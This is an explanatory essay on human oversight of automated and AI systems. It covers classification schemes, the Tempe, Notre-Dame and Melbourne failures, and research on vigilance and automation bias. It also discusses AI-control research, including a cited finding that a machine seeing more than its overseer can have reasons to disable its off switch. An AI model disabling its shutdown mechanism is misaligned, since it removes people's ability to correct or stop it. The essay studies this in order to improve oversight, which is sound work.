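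Whether a query is real depends on the whole computation. Chiodo and colleagues imagine a program that tries to guess a whole number *n*, given only that *n* is the sum of two other whole numbers, *m* and *k*. Its first query is whether *m* is even. The answer rules out no value of *n*, because *k* could be anything, so this query is not real. Its second query is whether *k* is even. Together with the first answer, the second settles whether *n* is even or odd, so the second query is real. Without the first answer, the second would have revealed nothing about *n* either.

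An inspector therefore can't go through a list of a system's questions and mark the ones that matter. Counting real queries can also misrepresent who has influence. If one employee answered the question about *m* and another answered the question about *k*, only the second would have answered a real query, although the result depends equally on both answers.

The example uses a stricter definition than the paper's formal one, which requires only that the computation branches at the question and that more than one output is possible afterwards. The question about *m* would count under the formal definition. The stricter definition is more useful, because the formal one would let a developer add idle questions early in a run and count them all as real.

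### Three ways to plan a trip

Chiodo and colleagues illustrate the three setups with a program that plans a driver's route.

With trivial monitoring, the driver enters a starting point and a destination, and the program shows one route. The driver can take it or ignore it.

With an endpoint action, the program shows several routes, labelled "fastest", "most fuel efficient", "most reliable" and so on, and the driver picks one. The driver has a real choice, but only among the routes listed.

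With involved interaction, the driver might type "I want to visit my sibling". The program asks when they are travelling, when they need to arrive, what they need to bring and whether anyone is coming along, doing calculations between questions. It couldn't ask everything on a form at the start, because one answer may determine the next question. In the end it may suggest a route, or it may suggest taking the train because traffic is bad, going on a day closer to the sibling's birthday, or staying at home because of the weather.

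The classification depends on where one takes the computation to begin. In the first version, the driver chooses the destination, which could be seen as plenty of influence, but the scheme treats that choice as input supplied before the computation begins. If the program started by prompting the driver for a destination, the same information would be the answer to a real query.

Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, find a similar problem with their own classification of human roles, which is based on cause and effect. A car might need the driver's confirmation to change lanes but choose its route unless the driver objects. The driver's role is different in each process, so it makes little sense to ask what kind of control the driver has over the car as a whole.

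### Twenty questions or a million options

Many systems ask a fixed number of questions. Suppose the route planner always asks twenty, each with a yes-or-no answer. There are 2^20, or 1,048,576, possible sequences of answers, and each leads to a result. Instead of asking anything, the program could work out the result of every sequence and let the driver choose one. In theory, this single choice gives the driver the same power over the result as answering the questions would, even if some questions depend on earlier answers.

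In practice, nobody could make the choice. Reading the list at one route per second would take twelve days without sleep, while answering twenty questions takes a few minutes. Chiodo and colleagues point out that the list would be unmanageable, and conclude that designers have to consider people's limits as well as the mathematics. How the program presents the questions also matters. If the twenty questions don't depend on each other, the program could put them on a form with twenty boxes. That form also counts as one big question, but most people could fill it in easily.

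Fixed-length dialogues are harder to place in the scheme. One version of the paper puts them between endpoint action and involved interaction. Another classes them as involved interaction that doesn't use the full potential of a Turing reduction.

Every real conversation has a limit, if only because the person's shift ends. Taken strictly, "no number fixed in advance" would exclude any system that caps its questions, even at ten thousand, a limit nobody ever reaches. A more practical test would be whether the program can choose its next question based on the last answer. That would distinguish a planner that follows up on "I'm bringing a piano" from one that moves on to the next item.

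### Do more questions make a system safer?

Chiodo and colleagues argue that involved interaction has the greatest potential to make a system reliable. Their argument goes roughly like this:

1. The developer has to take the person as given.
2. With the same person, a program that can ask repeatedly can solve more problems than a program that can ask only once.
3. More real queries give the person more influence on the result and more chances to bring in their own values.
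4. They also give the person more chances to notice a mistake before the system produces its output.
5. To ask a question, the program has to put part of its work into terms that a person can understand, which makes the process more transparent.
6. So the setups that rely most on human input have the greatest potential for safety, transparency and reliability.

The person answering the program's questions may not be a fixed part of the system. Someone who carefully answers one question about each loan may start skimming if the program asks fifteen, and Chiodo and colleagues warn that long interactions can cause fatigue. If the extra questions make the answers worse, the two setups no longer use the same oracle. An employer can also hire or train better people, which might help more than redesigning the dialogue.

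**Does solving more problems mean getting more answers right?** Step 2 is mathematically true, but it assumes that the oracle always gives the program the answers it needs, and people make mistakes. Suppose an employee answers each question correctly 95 per cent of the time and her errors are independent. If the program asks her twenty questions and needs every answer to be correct, it has a 36 per cent chance of getting what it needs.

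Asking more questions can also make a result more reliable. If three such employees answer the same question independently and the program follows the majority, it will be right more than 99 per cent of the time. The effect on reliability depends on whether the extra answers check the earlier ones or merely build on them, and you can't tell which from the number of real queries.

Work on "debate", a proposed method for supervising AI systems more capable than their supervisors, shows that a few well-placed checks can cover a long calculation. In *Debate is efficient with your time*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) study two AI systems that argue opposite sides before a judge. One debater writes out every step of a calculation, and the other either accepts it or points to a step that is wrong. The judge checks only that step. For a calculation with *s* simple logical steps, the judge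 reads at most log₂(*s*) + 3 bits. For 1,048,576 steps, the limit is 23 bits, of which 20 identify the disputed step and 3 give its claimed result and two inputs.

An earlier paper, *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023), presents protocols in which the number of human judgments stays the same however long the calculation is, and extends them to people whose answers are partly random. The proofs concern idealised debaters and assume, for instance, that an honest debater can find the error. Still, they show that a system can be reliable without asking for more human judgments as its task grows.

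Some experimental evidence also supports asking people for input less often. In *IG-MCTS* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), 14 people navigated a maze using an inaccurate map, with help from a robot that had accurate local information. The robot communicated only when this was likely to be useful enough. Compared with remote control and with a robot that followed instructions, this cut communication by more than 97 per cent and reduced mental effort, with about the same performance. However, the study was small and a maze is a simple task.

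The point at which a system asks for human approval also matters. *Stop Hand-Holding Your Coding Agent* (2026) examined a public collection of instructions for AI programs that write and run software. About 36 per cent of the instructions required human approval at some point, mostly before actions that were destructive or financial, or that affected live or outside systems. The paper recommends asking for approval at the irreversible step and leaving routine steps alone. Such a system might ask fewer questions than one that asked about everything, but a person would still see the decisions that are hardest to undo.

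Chiodo and colleagues define a query as real only if the program's output depends on the person's answer. This excludes a case that worries them, in which a program displays an important-looking question and then discards the reply. However, an inspector would need to understand the program to tell whether a query is real.

They also mention a program that deliberately does the opposite of what the person answers, which they call immoral. But it can have as many real queries as an obedient program, because its output depends just as much on the answers. The definition measures whether an answer changes the output, whereas people who want control care how it changes the output. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's tracking condition handles this case better, because a system that reliably acts against a person's reasons isn't responding to those reasons in the right way.

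A program that follows its instructions may still request human input on the wrong things. A bank's program could prompt an employee with a dozen questions about how to round an applicant's income and none about whether the applicant's postcode should matter. All twelve questions are real queries if the rounding affects the score. Chiodo and colleagues concede that many small exchanges can hide shallow involvement.

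People who are more involved in a process often notice more of its mistakes. A driver whose planner asks which ferry they prefer, for example, will realise that it has picked the wrong town. But Baum and Laux think that people who help to run a process may also lose the distance they need to judge it. A clinician who works for a long time with a program that predicts which patients will deteriorate may gradually start to assess risk the way it does. She can still overrule the program, but she is now more likely to miss the same cases it misses. If nobody else can oversee the process in real time, Baum and Laux recommend independent systemic or compliance oversight.

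A program that asks more questions may not be much more transparent. Chiodo and colleagues picture a chain of opaque calculations with understandable questions in between, so the opaque parts make up a smaller share of the whole as the number of questions grows. But if a neural network does something inscrutable between the third question and the fourth, adding ten questions elsewhere doesn't change that. A question also shows what information the program is asking for, but not necessarily what it will do with the answer. And Chiodo and colleagues accept that every extra question adds branches, which makes the program's course harder to predict.

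The argument better supports giving people opportunities than asking them as many real questions as possible. The word "potential" in the conclusion allows for this reading. A developer who wanted a safer loan program would do better to find the two or three points where an employee has information the program lacks, and ask the employee there.

### A person who can only press stop

The scheme's most debatable feature is its treatment of stopping. Because a halt doesn't count as an output, a person who can only stop a machine is always classed as a trivial monitor, however attentive and well informed. Yet stopping the machine in time may be all that safety requires when the operator of a loitering munition notices an ambulance beside the target, or a passenger sees that a driverless car is heading for a cyclist.

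Chiodo and colleagues don't count stopping a system as an output because nearly every machine has an off switch or a plug. If they did, almost any system could pass as one in which a person contributes to the result, and the bank whose employee only clicks "confirm" would look much like the bank whose employee answers questions. The rule usefully separates the power to block a result from the power to shape it.

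The word "trivial" is more of a problem. Chiodo and colleagues say they are concerned with preventing harm rather than improving average performance, and the power to stop a machine can be important for preventing harm. They acknowledge this in a footnote, which calls halting potentially a "crucial safety role" and cites Crootof and colleagues' description of people as gatekeepers at the end of the loop. They also observe that common designs for working with AI have the person correct the machine's output and don't provide for abandoning the task. A person needs only to recognise an error to stop the machine, but may need to be as capable as the machine to correct its output.

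The rule also makes the classification depend on labels. Suppose a bank employee can click "approve" or "stop" for each loan a program proposes. If "stop" ends the process without a decision, she is a trivial monitor. If the bank renames the button "refuse" and sends the applicant a letter, she chooses between two possible outputs, so she performs an endpoint action. Her work is the same in both cases, and the applicant gets no money when she clicks that button, whatever it is called.

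Baum and Laux draw a distinction that the three setups don't capture. They call a person a "gate" if the machine cannot act until that person approves, and a "switch" if the machine will act unless the person objects in time. They count a gate as being in the loop and a switch as being on the loop. Both can only let the machine proceed or stop it, so Chiodo and colleagues would class both as trivial monitors.

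The two arrangements differ when the person does nothing, perhaps because they have fallen asleep or the enemy has jammed the radio. The machine then goes ahead if it has a switch but doesn't act if it has a gate. For a munition that hunts radars, the gate is safer for any civilians nearby. For a system that shoots down incoming missiles, a closed gate lets them through. A designer has to decide whether a wrong action or a missed one is worse, and counting real queries doesn't help with that.

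According to *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (2026), a gate provides no oversight if the person there routinely approves whatever reaches it. An attentive person with a switch could do more good than an inattentive person at a gate.

The value of a bare choice between "go" and "stop" can be calculated. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) analyses a robot built to do what is best for a human but uncertain what that is. The robot can act at once, switch itself off, or propose an action and wait while the human decides whether to switch it off.

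Suppose the robot thinks there is a 60 per cent chance that its action would benefit the human by 10 points and a 40 per cent chance that it would harm the human by 10. Acting at once is worth 2 points on average (0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10), and switching itself off is worth 0. If the robot waits and the human can tell which case it is, the human will allow the good action and stop the bad one, so waiting is worth 6 points on average (0.6 × 10). This is three times the value of acting at once, even though the human has answered no real query in the sense used by Chiodo and colleagues.

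Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that if the human is perfectly rational, waiting is never worse for such a robot than the alternatives, and is strictly better whenever the robot thinks its action might be either good or bad. But the result depends on the human's judgment. If the human in the example made the right choice only 60 per cent of the time in both cases, waiting would be worth 2 points, the same as acting at once, and with a less reliable human it would be worse. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of an automated car taking a toddler to preschool alone, where it would be irresponsible to show the child a big red off switch.

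The human also has to see enough of what is going on. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) changes the model so that the human and the machine may each see only part of the situation, and finds that the machine can then have new reasons to disable the switch, even though it is trying to help. If the human sees everything the machine sees, the machine can always leave the decision to the human. The munition's operator still has the button when the camera doesn't show the ambulance, but can only guess whether to press it.

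## Five places where human-in-the-loop oversight fails

The munition's operator might fail to save the ambulance because they had stopped watching the screen. Even an operator who never looked away could fail if the software labelled the ambulance a radar truck, the video arrived ten seconds late, or the army punished operators who abort attacks.

Chiodo and colleagues sort failures of human-in-the-loop oversight into five categories by where they arise: the machine's components, the process and workflow, the human-machine interface, the human, and "exogenous circumstances", meaning outside pressures. The categories range from purely digital faults to society's expectations, and only one of them includes lapses in monitoring.

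### What can go wrong in each

Some oversight failures begin in the machine itself, for example when it receives an unexpected input. A bank's program trained on applicants with monthly salaries may misread a fisherman who earns his whole income in four months of the year. The program still produces a normal-looking score, so the employee who reviews it sees no sign of trouble. If a program adapts during use, an employee who has learned where it tends to err may find that it now errs somewhere else. Some outputs are also unfalsifiable. If a hiring program reports that a candidate "lacks leadership potential", a reviewer has nothing to check that against.

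Failures of process and workflow come from how an organisation arranges the work. The overseer may have too little power, like the Polish client advisors whose managers forbade overrides, or may hear about a problem too late to act. Other process failures include unrealistic expectations, conflicts of interest, lack of rest and missing disaster plans. A good process allows for inevitable human mistakes. For example, a company can use a separate encryption key for each client, so that an employee who loses one key affects only one client.

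Sometimes the information exists but doesn't reach the person in a usable form. Suppose a day nurse silences a monitor's alarm while she changes a drip, and the night nurse who takes over sees a quiet screen and assumes all is well. Chiodo and colleagues class bad handovers as interface failures, along with incomprehensible messages, poor documentation and screens that change with every update. They also include insufficient training, presumably because people may need training to understand even a clear display.

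The human category includes fatigue, stress and automation bias, but also intentions that conflict with the job and lack of courage. A junior doctor may know that a program has misread a scan and still sign the incorrect report because her head of department chose the program. People also do things that nobody planned for, such as uploading sensitive files to cloud storage that isn't secure enough.

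Oversight that would otherwise work can fail because of outside circumstances. For example, a law might require a person to review every suspended benefit payment within 24 hours but provide no money for staff. The reviewers would have to approve cases they hadn't read, and a better interface wouldn't help them. Political pressure and unreasonable public expectations can also make oversight fail.

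### Where the categories come from

The taxonomy grew out of one author's conversations with companies. The author served on the ethics advisory board of a startup accelerator, and between 2020 and 2022 consulted with more than 25 AI startups and held intensive workshops with three more companies. People at these companies could usually describe in detail how their technology might fail, but they had thought less about everything around it. Several times the author heard some version of "This problem would be human error, and not a problem in our technology". Chiodo and colleagues concluded that developers needed more specific categories than "human error". They then compared their observations with research on industrial automation, human error and AI oversight, and found many of the same failure modes under other headings.

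This is decent evidence of what developers overlook, but weaker evidence of how oversight fails in a hospital or an army, because it comes from startups' worries rather than accident records. The taxonomy gives no frequencies, so an employer can't use it to decide whether to spend money on training or a better alarm. Chiodo and colleagues call the choice of five categories pragmatic and say the lists within them are incomplete, though they think the categories capture most failures.

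The categories overlap. The taxonomy lists lack of rest as a process failure and fatigue as a human one, but an overseer on a double shift may well suffer from both. It puts "poor safety culture" under outside circumstances, though a company largely makes its own culture. Two investigators could therefore classify the same accident differently. This does little harm if they use the taxonomy as a checklist, but statistics based on the taxonomy would be unreliable.

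Sterz and colleagues, whose conditions for effective oversight apply to any kind of overseer, group the relevant factors into technical design, the human and the environment. Chiodo and colleagues found many of the same failure modes in that work, but say the startups' concerns often arose at the boundaries between people, processes and technical details. Chiodo and colleagues' scheme separates machine errors from a display that hides them, and an employer's workflow from outside pressures. This is useful because different people have to fix these problems. An engineer who knows only that the "technical design" failed might retrain a model when the display just needed a clearer warning message.

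Chiodo and colleagues also expect different failures in each of their three setups. In trivial monitoring, they expect the human category to matter most, since a passive person may tire, trust the machine too much or lack the courage to stop it. The setup can also hide a process failure, such as a stop button that nobody feels authorised to press. In an endpoint action, everything depends on one human decision, so they consider the interface critical. A confusing display or a late notification can spoil the decision, and no later step will catch the mistake. Involved interaction leaves more room for unclear roles, interface problems, fatigue, small biases that add up, and a machine that adapts to its user in unintended ways.

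These predictions are plausible, but they come from reasoning about the setups, not from comparing accidents. Three real cases give some idea of how the taxonomy works in practice. In their consultations, Chiodo and colleagues found it helpful to explain accidents with the "Swiss cheese model", in which each layer of defence has holes and an accident happens when the holes line up. If that is right, closing a single hole can sometimes be enough to prevent an accident.

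### Tempe, 2018: the brakes that waited for the driver

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car was driving itself along a road in Tempe, Arizona, with one operator in the driver's seat. A woman was pushing a bicycle across the road where there was no crosswalk. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed the next few seconds from the car's data and cameras in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). The car had radar, cameras and lidar, a sensor that measures distance with laser light.

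| Seconds before impact | What happened |
|---|---|
| 6 | The operator looked down towards the bottom of the centre console, where she had put her phone. |
| 5.6 | The radar detected the pedestrian about 350 feet (107 metres) ahead. The software classified her as a vehicle that was not in the car's path. |
| 5.2 | The lidar detected her, and the software changed the label to "other", an unknown object, and predicted that it would stay where it was. |
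| 4.2 | The label changed back to "vehicle". |
| 3.9 | The car came out of a bend. The software predicted that the "vehicle" would travel along the lane to the car's left. |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | The label switched several times between "vehicle" and "other". |
| 2.6 | The label changed to "bicycle". The software first predicted that it would stay still, then that it would travel along the left lane. |
| 1.5 | The label changed to "other" again. The object was now partly in the car's lane, and the software planned to steer around it. |
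| 1.2 | The label changed to "bicycle", fully in the car's path. It was too late to steer around it. The software suppressed braking for one second and gave no alert. |
| About 1 | The operator looked up at the road. |
| 0.2 | The suppression ended. The car sounded an alert and began a plan to slow down gradually. |
| 0.02 | The operator turned the steering wheel. The car was travelling at 39 mph. |
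| 0.7 after impact | The operator braked. |

The wrong labels did so much damage because the software discarded an object's tracking history whenever its label changed. Each change registered the woman as a new object, so the software never detected that she was walking across the road. Uber's engineers had also not programmed it to account for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk. The company's test cars had driven the route about 50,000 times by then, and its operator training covered jaywalkers.

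The engineers deliberately suppressed braking for one second because they worried that the car would brake violently for hazards that weren't there. During that second, the car checked the hazard and the operator had a chance to take over. If the danger remained, the software would brake hard only if this could still prevent the collision. Otherwise it would sound an alert and slow down gradually, rather than brake hard to make the crash less severe.

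Uber relied on the operator to deal with emergencies, but the car didn't alert her when one began. This part of the design is hard to place in the taxonomy, but it fits better as both a process failure and an interface failure than as a malfunction, because the software did what its engineers intended. The process failed because the company gave the operator a job she had almost no time to do, and the interface failed because the alert came a second after the software had identified the danger.

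Chiodo and colleagues analyse the same crash, but their account differs from the NTSB's. They write that the software predicted a collision 1.5 seconds before impact and began evasive action. In fact, it had only planned to steer around an object at that point, and when it recognised the emergency 0.3 seconds later, it suppressed braking. They don't mention the suppression, although it supports their argument. They also list fatigue among the causes, but the NTSB found no evidence of it.

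The most important difference is over how much time the operator had. Her job was to watch the road, and the NTSB calculated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to notice the pedestrian and start to respond. The operator was streaming a television show throughout the trip, and by the time she looked up she had about one second left. Chiodo and colleagues stress that an alert 0.2 seconds before impact gave her virtually no time to take control, which is true of somebody who waits for an alert.

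Uber had made such a lapse more likely to be fatal. Until the autumn of 2017, each test car carried two people, one to watch the road and the other to record unusual events. Uber then gave both jobs to one person, which let it put more cars on the road. A camera recorded the operator, but Uber rarely reviewed the footage. Even so, it caught 18 operators breaking its rule against using phones between April 2017 and February 2018, so it had reason to know the danger. Arizona had no process for approving such tests, and the NTSB named the state's weak oversight as a contributing factor.

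Leaving the car's original emergency brakes switched on is the change with the best evidence behind it. The car was a Volvo with its own system for detecting pedestrians and braking. Uber had disabled that system during automated driving because its radars and Uber's could interfere with each other and the brakes couldn't prioritise between conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated the crash with its system on, using 20 variations in how the pedestrian moved. Even with no response from the driver, the car avoided her in 17 of them and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. The simulation assumed that the sensors worked perfectly, but in a British test with a dummy on a closed track, the system also either avoided the collision or greatly reduced the car's speed. After the crash, Uber changed its radar frequency and kept Volvo's system on.

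Removing the suppression might have saved her life, but this is less certain. The recorded speeds imply that the car was about 22 metres away when the suppression began. At the strongest braking the police measured for that car and road, it would have needed about 21 metres to stop. Brakes take a moment to reach full force, so the car would probably still have hit her, but much more slowly. Uber would also have had to raise the software's braking limits, which were well below what the car could do.

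### Notre-Dame, 2019: a check in the wrong attic

The fire alarm at Notre-Dame cathedral in Paris was much simpler than Uber's car. It detected smoke and displayed a message, and people decided whether to call the fire brigade. Chiodo and colleagues class this as an endpoint action.

At 6:18 pm on 15 April 2019, a red light on the alarm panel at Notre-Dame signalled a fire, according to a New York Times investigation carried by the NZ Herald. The employee watching the panel had been in the job for three days. He had started at seven that morning and was on the second half of a double shift because his replacement hadn't turned up. He radioed a guard, who went to the wrong building and found nothing.

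According to Chiodo and colleagues, the guard had climbed to the attic of the sacristy, next to the cathedral. The employee then called his manager instead of the fire brigade but couldn't reach him. When the manager called back, he told the guard to go to the attic of the cathedral itself, where the fire was already raging. By the time the guard radioed the employee to call the fire brigade, it was 6:48, half an hour after the first alarm.

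Early reports gave slightly different times. Hot Air's *First fire alarm at Notre Dame sounded 23 minutes before second alarm* (2019) quotes a prosecutor who put the first alarm at 6:20 and said that people found the fire after a second alarm at 6:43. In both accounts, more than twenty minutes passed between the first alarm and the discovery of the fire.

The interface failed. In the newspaper's reconstruction, the panel gave a location in a form that a newcomer could hardly use. It displayed the zone "Attic Nave Sacristy", then the code ZDA-110-3-15-1 for one of more than 160 detectors and manual alarms, and finally words meaning that the detector was in the "framework", the staff's name for the cathedral's wooden attic. This differs from the account by Chiodo and colleagues, who write that the system sent the word "fire" without specifying exactly where. The security company says its employee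 passed on the location properly, but church officials say people listening on the radio heard only "Attic Nave Sacristy".

Chiodo and colleagues list "lacking courage" among the causes because the employee called his manager first. That may be unfair, since a guard had just told him there was no fire and the procedure was to confirm a fire before calling for help. He would have had to go against both on his third day. The more serious mistake was treating the guard's report as evidence about the cathedral's attic when the guard hadn't been there.

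A clearer message, such as "Fire in the main cathedral attic", would have been the easiest fix. But one person would still have had to read it and another to understand it over a radio, and even a guard who took the right stairs needed about six minutes to reach the attic. A deadline would have been safer. If the rules had required the employee to call the fire brigade unless somebody checked the right attic within ten minutes, he would have called at 6:28 at the latest. Firefighters reached the cathedral roughly ten minutes after the actual call, so they might have arrived before 6:44, when a tourist photographed the building against a clear sky.

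Nobody can be sure they would have saved the roof. The response plan had underestimated how fast a fire would spread, and the attic had no sprinklers or fire walls. The building-conservation article *Notre Dame* argues that sprinklers could have put out the fire before anyone needed to call for help. Officials had decided against them because they thought the electrical wiring would endanger the old timber.

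An automatic call to the fire brigade would have removed the delay. Chiodo and colleagues write that French fire alarms never make such calls, to avoid sending firefighters out for nothing, and they classify this as an unreasonable law. The rule is reasonable for an office building, where a toaster can set off the alarm, but it makes less sense for an attic full of medieval oak, where a false alarm takes up an hour of the fire brigade's time and a late call can lead to the loss of the roof.

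### Melbourne, 2025: a warning without a search

On 3 April 2025, two men carried guns into the Melbourne Cricket Ground, where about 82,000 people were watching an Australian football match. The ground used AI-based scanners from the American company Evolv, which people walk through without stopping. When a scanner raises an alert, a guard is supposed to take the person aside, search their bag and check them with a handheld metal detector.

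The scanners worked this time. The chief executive of the Melbourne Cricket Club, which manages the ground, said in its *Statement* (2025) that they had "identified items of concern" but that the manual check had not been thorough enough. The football league also told AFL (2025), its own news site, that guards had failed to search the men properly after an alert. Chiodo and colleagues, citing later press reports, add that nobody had scanned the men with a handheld wand.

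Information Age's *AI scanners not to blame for guns incident says MCG* reports that police found the guns only because the men behaved badly and refused to leave. One of the men had a loaded revolver and a container of ammunition, and a court later sentenced him to 22 months in prison, according to AAP's *Man jailed for bringing loaded firearm into packed MCG*.

The MCG's chief executive blamed the breach on human error. Conor Healy, who studies security technology at the research company IPVM, gave a different explanation in *Security Breach at MCG Raises Questions About AI Screening Technology* (Robertson and Chwasta, 2025). He said that between 5 and 60 per cent of the scanners' checks can produce false alarms, depending on how sensitive the operator makes the scanners. Guards who keep finding umbrellas and laptops may stop searching carefully, or may not have time to search everyone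 in a large crowd.

The second check could be demanding for the guards. Evolv says that its two-lane scanner can screen up to 4,000 people an hour. At a false-alarm rate of 5 per cent, the guards would have to search 200 people an hour, or one every 18 seconds. At 60 per cent, they would have to search one every 1.5 seconds. Even at the lower rate, a crowd of 82,000 would set off about 4,100 false alarms, and a guard who assumed that the next alert was false would almost always be right.

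However, this doesn't prove that false alarms caused the breach. Healy didn't know how the ground had set up its scanners, and the security consultant Neil Fergus told Robertson and Chwasta that a properly calibrated system produces very few false alarms. It's also unclear whether the club cut security staff after installing the scanners, because it declined to say. Healy knew of businesses that had, and Evolv has advertised savings of up to 70 per cent on screening costs. In MEAA (2025), the stadium workers' union asked management about the number of guards, their training and the accuracy of the machines. Without those answers, an investigator can't tell whether a guard was careless or had an impossible job.

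The Melbourne case is also an endpoint action, but it fits the predictions of Chiodo and colleagues less well than Notre-Dame does. They consider the interface critical in such setups, as it was at Notre-Dame. In Melbourne the alert apparently got through, and the problem was in the search that should have followed. Two cases can't refute a prediction about what is more likely, but a designer who concentrated on making the alert clear would have missed the problem in Melbourne.

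A gate that stays shut after an alert until a guard records a completed search would have stopped the men. As it was, a flagged person could walk into the ground if the guards did nothing. A gate wouldn't guarantee a careful search, but if it is true that nobody used a wand on these men, even a routine search might have found a loaded revolver. The drawback is that, with false alarms at the high end of Healy's range, thousands of people would be stuck in the queue when the match started. The club would have to hire more guards or make the scanners less sensitive, which could let some weapons through.

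### Six recommendations

Chiodo and colleagues end with six general recommendations for people who design or regulate human-in-the-loop systems. Some would have helped more than others in these cases.

1. **Define the setup, and aim for more than trivial monitoring if possible.** Writing down the setup could have helped in Tempe, because it would have shown how much the car depended on one person for emergency braking. Giving that person more questions to answer would not have helped at 44 mph. In Melbourne, a written definition might have revealed that people could enter without the second check.

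2. **Don't bolt a human onto an existing workflow.** This applies to all three cases. Notre-Dame had detectors that could pick up tiny amounts of smoke, but the response to them began with a long climb. In Melbourne the club needed enough guards for the number of alerts, and Uber needed to work out what its second operator had contributed before removing that person.

3. **Write guidelines for meaningful oversight that take account of different setups.** Tempe is the clearest case, since Arizona didn't ask companies how they would deal with inattentive operators. The NTSB later recommended that it should. At Notre-Dame there was already a rule about human involvement, to check before calling, and new guidelines would have helped only if they had changed it.

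4. **Match what you expect of people to what they can do.** This might have saved Notre-Dame's roof, where a man in his first week had to interpret a detector code at the end of an eleven-hour day. It also applies to Tempe. Uber expected its operators to hold their hands above the wheel and a foot above the brake while the car drove itself. It would apply to Melbourne too if the guards had more people to search than they could manage.

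5. **Prevent people from becoming "moral crumple zones".** This is the researcher Madeleine Elish's term for people who take the blame for a system over which they had little control. Such measures mostly work after the harm, so they wouldn't have helped the guard in Paris find the right stairs. But a company that expects to answer for a crash itself has more reason to pay for a second operator, and a stadium that can't simply blame its guards has more reason to count its false alarms.

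6. **Understand the trade-off between legal clarity and technical explainability.** Chiodo and colleagues argue that frequent exchanges between a person and a machine make the process easier to explain but make it harder to establish whose contribution caused the harm. None of these three arrangements had that much back-and-forth, so this recommendation would have made no difference to them.

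## Why people miss a machine's errors

A rested, honest and well-trained guard can still let a weapon into a stadium. Psychologists have studied such failures since the Second World War and have found at least four causes. People miss things that rarely appear, become less attentive during a long watch, rely too much on a machine's advice, and lose skills they no longer use. An employer who blames all four on carelessness may choose the wrong remedy. A rest break, for example, can restore a guard's attention, but the guard may still miss weapons because they are rare.

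### One weapon in 1,100 alerts

Suppose 80,000 people come to a match and four of them are armed. A scanner at the gate flags 90 per cent of the people with weapons and, by mistake, 5 per cent of everyone else. On average, this gives:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Armed | 3.6 | 0.4 | 4 |
| Unarmed | 4,000 | 75,996 | 79,996 |

The guards have to search about 4,000 people, and roughly one flag in 1,100 is real. If there are 20 guards, each searches about 200 people, and at least 16 guards find no weapon. Even if four armed people came to every match, a guard would search an armed person only once every five or six matches.

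The scanner is still useful, because a flagged visitor is about 18 times as likely to be armed as a visitor picked at random. But only one visitor in 20,000 is armed, so a guard who waved every flagged person through would be right 99.9 per cent of the time and would let in every weapon. Neither the guard nor a supervisor can therefore learn much from how often the guard is right.

A scanner that caught every weapon would hardly change the guards' job, since only one flag in 1,000 would be real. Cutting false alarms from 5 per cent to 1 per cent would help them much more, because they would search about 800 people and one flag in 220 would be real.

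### Rare targets

In 2005, Wolfe and colleagues measured how the rarity of targets affects detection in an artificial baggage-screening task. People missed 7 per cent of the targets when half the bags contained one, and 30 per cent when only one bag in a hundred did, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*. Psychologists call this increase in misses the prevalence effect.

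Someone can miss a target because they can't tell it from a harmless object, or because they want more evidence before they report it. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) pooled 62 comparisons from 29 publications and found that when targets were rare, people became much more reluctant to report one (by 1.8 standard deviations), but their ability to tell targets from other things did not reliably change. Professional radiologists and airport screeners did not differ reliably from novices. The true increase in reluctance may be smaller, because the largest shifts came from small studies, which can be a sign that journals preferred striking results.

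Caruso and colleagues also found that people became even more reluctant if they were told after every search whether they had been right, probably because nearly all of that feedback confirms that nothing was there. Guards get much the same feedback whenever they open a bag and find a laptop.

Most of these experiments used targets that appeared in 2 to 5 per cent of searches, so they are weak evidence about things as rare as the weapons in the stadium, which turn up in 0.09 per cent of searches. *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*, from the Association for Psychological Science, reports on a game with rarer targets, in which players looked for illegal items. Players found 92 per cent of the items that appeared more than 1 per cent of the time, but only 27 per cent of those that appeared less than 0.15 per cent of the time. If the guards did as badly as the players did with the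 rarest items, they would find only one of the three or four weapons that the scanner had flagged. This comparison is crude, because a guard can use a metal detector and feel inside a bag, while a player only looks at a picture.

Habit may explain part of the effect. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* notes that people who repeatedly answer "absent" sometimes do so too quickly. Someone who clicks "approve" hundreds of times a day could develop the same habit.

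### Long watches

In 1943 the British air force had the psychologist Norman Mackworth investigate why its radar operators were missing German submarines, according to *Understanding vigilance and its decrement* (Hemmerich, Luna and colleagues, 2025). Mackworth had people watch a pointer moving around a blank dial, one step a second. Twelve times in 20 minutes, or about once every hundred steps, the pointer skipped a step, and the watcher had to report it.

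*Vigilance and Target Detection* reports a fall in accuracy of about 10 per cent after half an hour, then a slower decline over the rest of a two-hour watch. Later experiments on many tasks found the same pattern, which psychologists call the vigilance decrement. At least half the loss usually comes in the first 15 minutes.

Mackworth also tried to prevent this decline in performance, as Shalev describes in *Mackworth’s clock is still ticking*. A half-hour break restored performance completely. People improved sharply after a telephone message urged them to try harder, although waiting for the call had made them worse overall. Other watchers saw a second display with an aircraft supposedly entering a danger zone and were told to be on high alert and expect more signals, but this made no difference.

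The prevalence effect is the tendency to miss things because they are rare, and it can make a guard miss a weapon in the first minute of a shift. The vigilance decrement is easy to confuse with it because it also involves rare events, but it is the further drop in detection as the shift goes on. This drop is probably a greater danger to someone who supervises a self-driving car than to a guard who is busy searching bags.

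Psychologists still disagree about what declines. Klein and Feltmate (2025), in *The vigilance decrement*, trace the dispute to two experiments published in 1963. Watchers became more reluctant to report a signal in one experiment and worse at telling signals from everything else in the other. A third possibility is that people stop attending to the display for a while because they look elsewhere or daydream. An employer would need to know which it is, since a sharper picture might help someone who can't make out the signal but not someone who isn't looking.

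### Relying on the machine

Automation bias can lead to two kinds of error. An error of omission is overlooking a problem because the machine gave no warning. An error of commission is following the machine's advice although other evidence shows that it is wrong. A radiologist makes an error of omission by missing a tumour the program didn't mark, and an error of commission by reporting a tumour only because the program marked a harmless spot.

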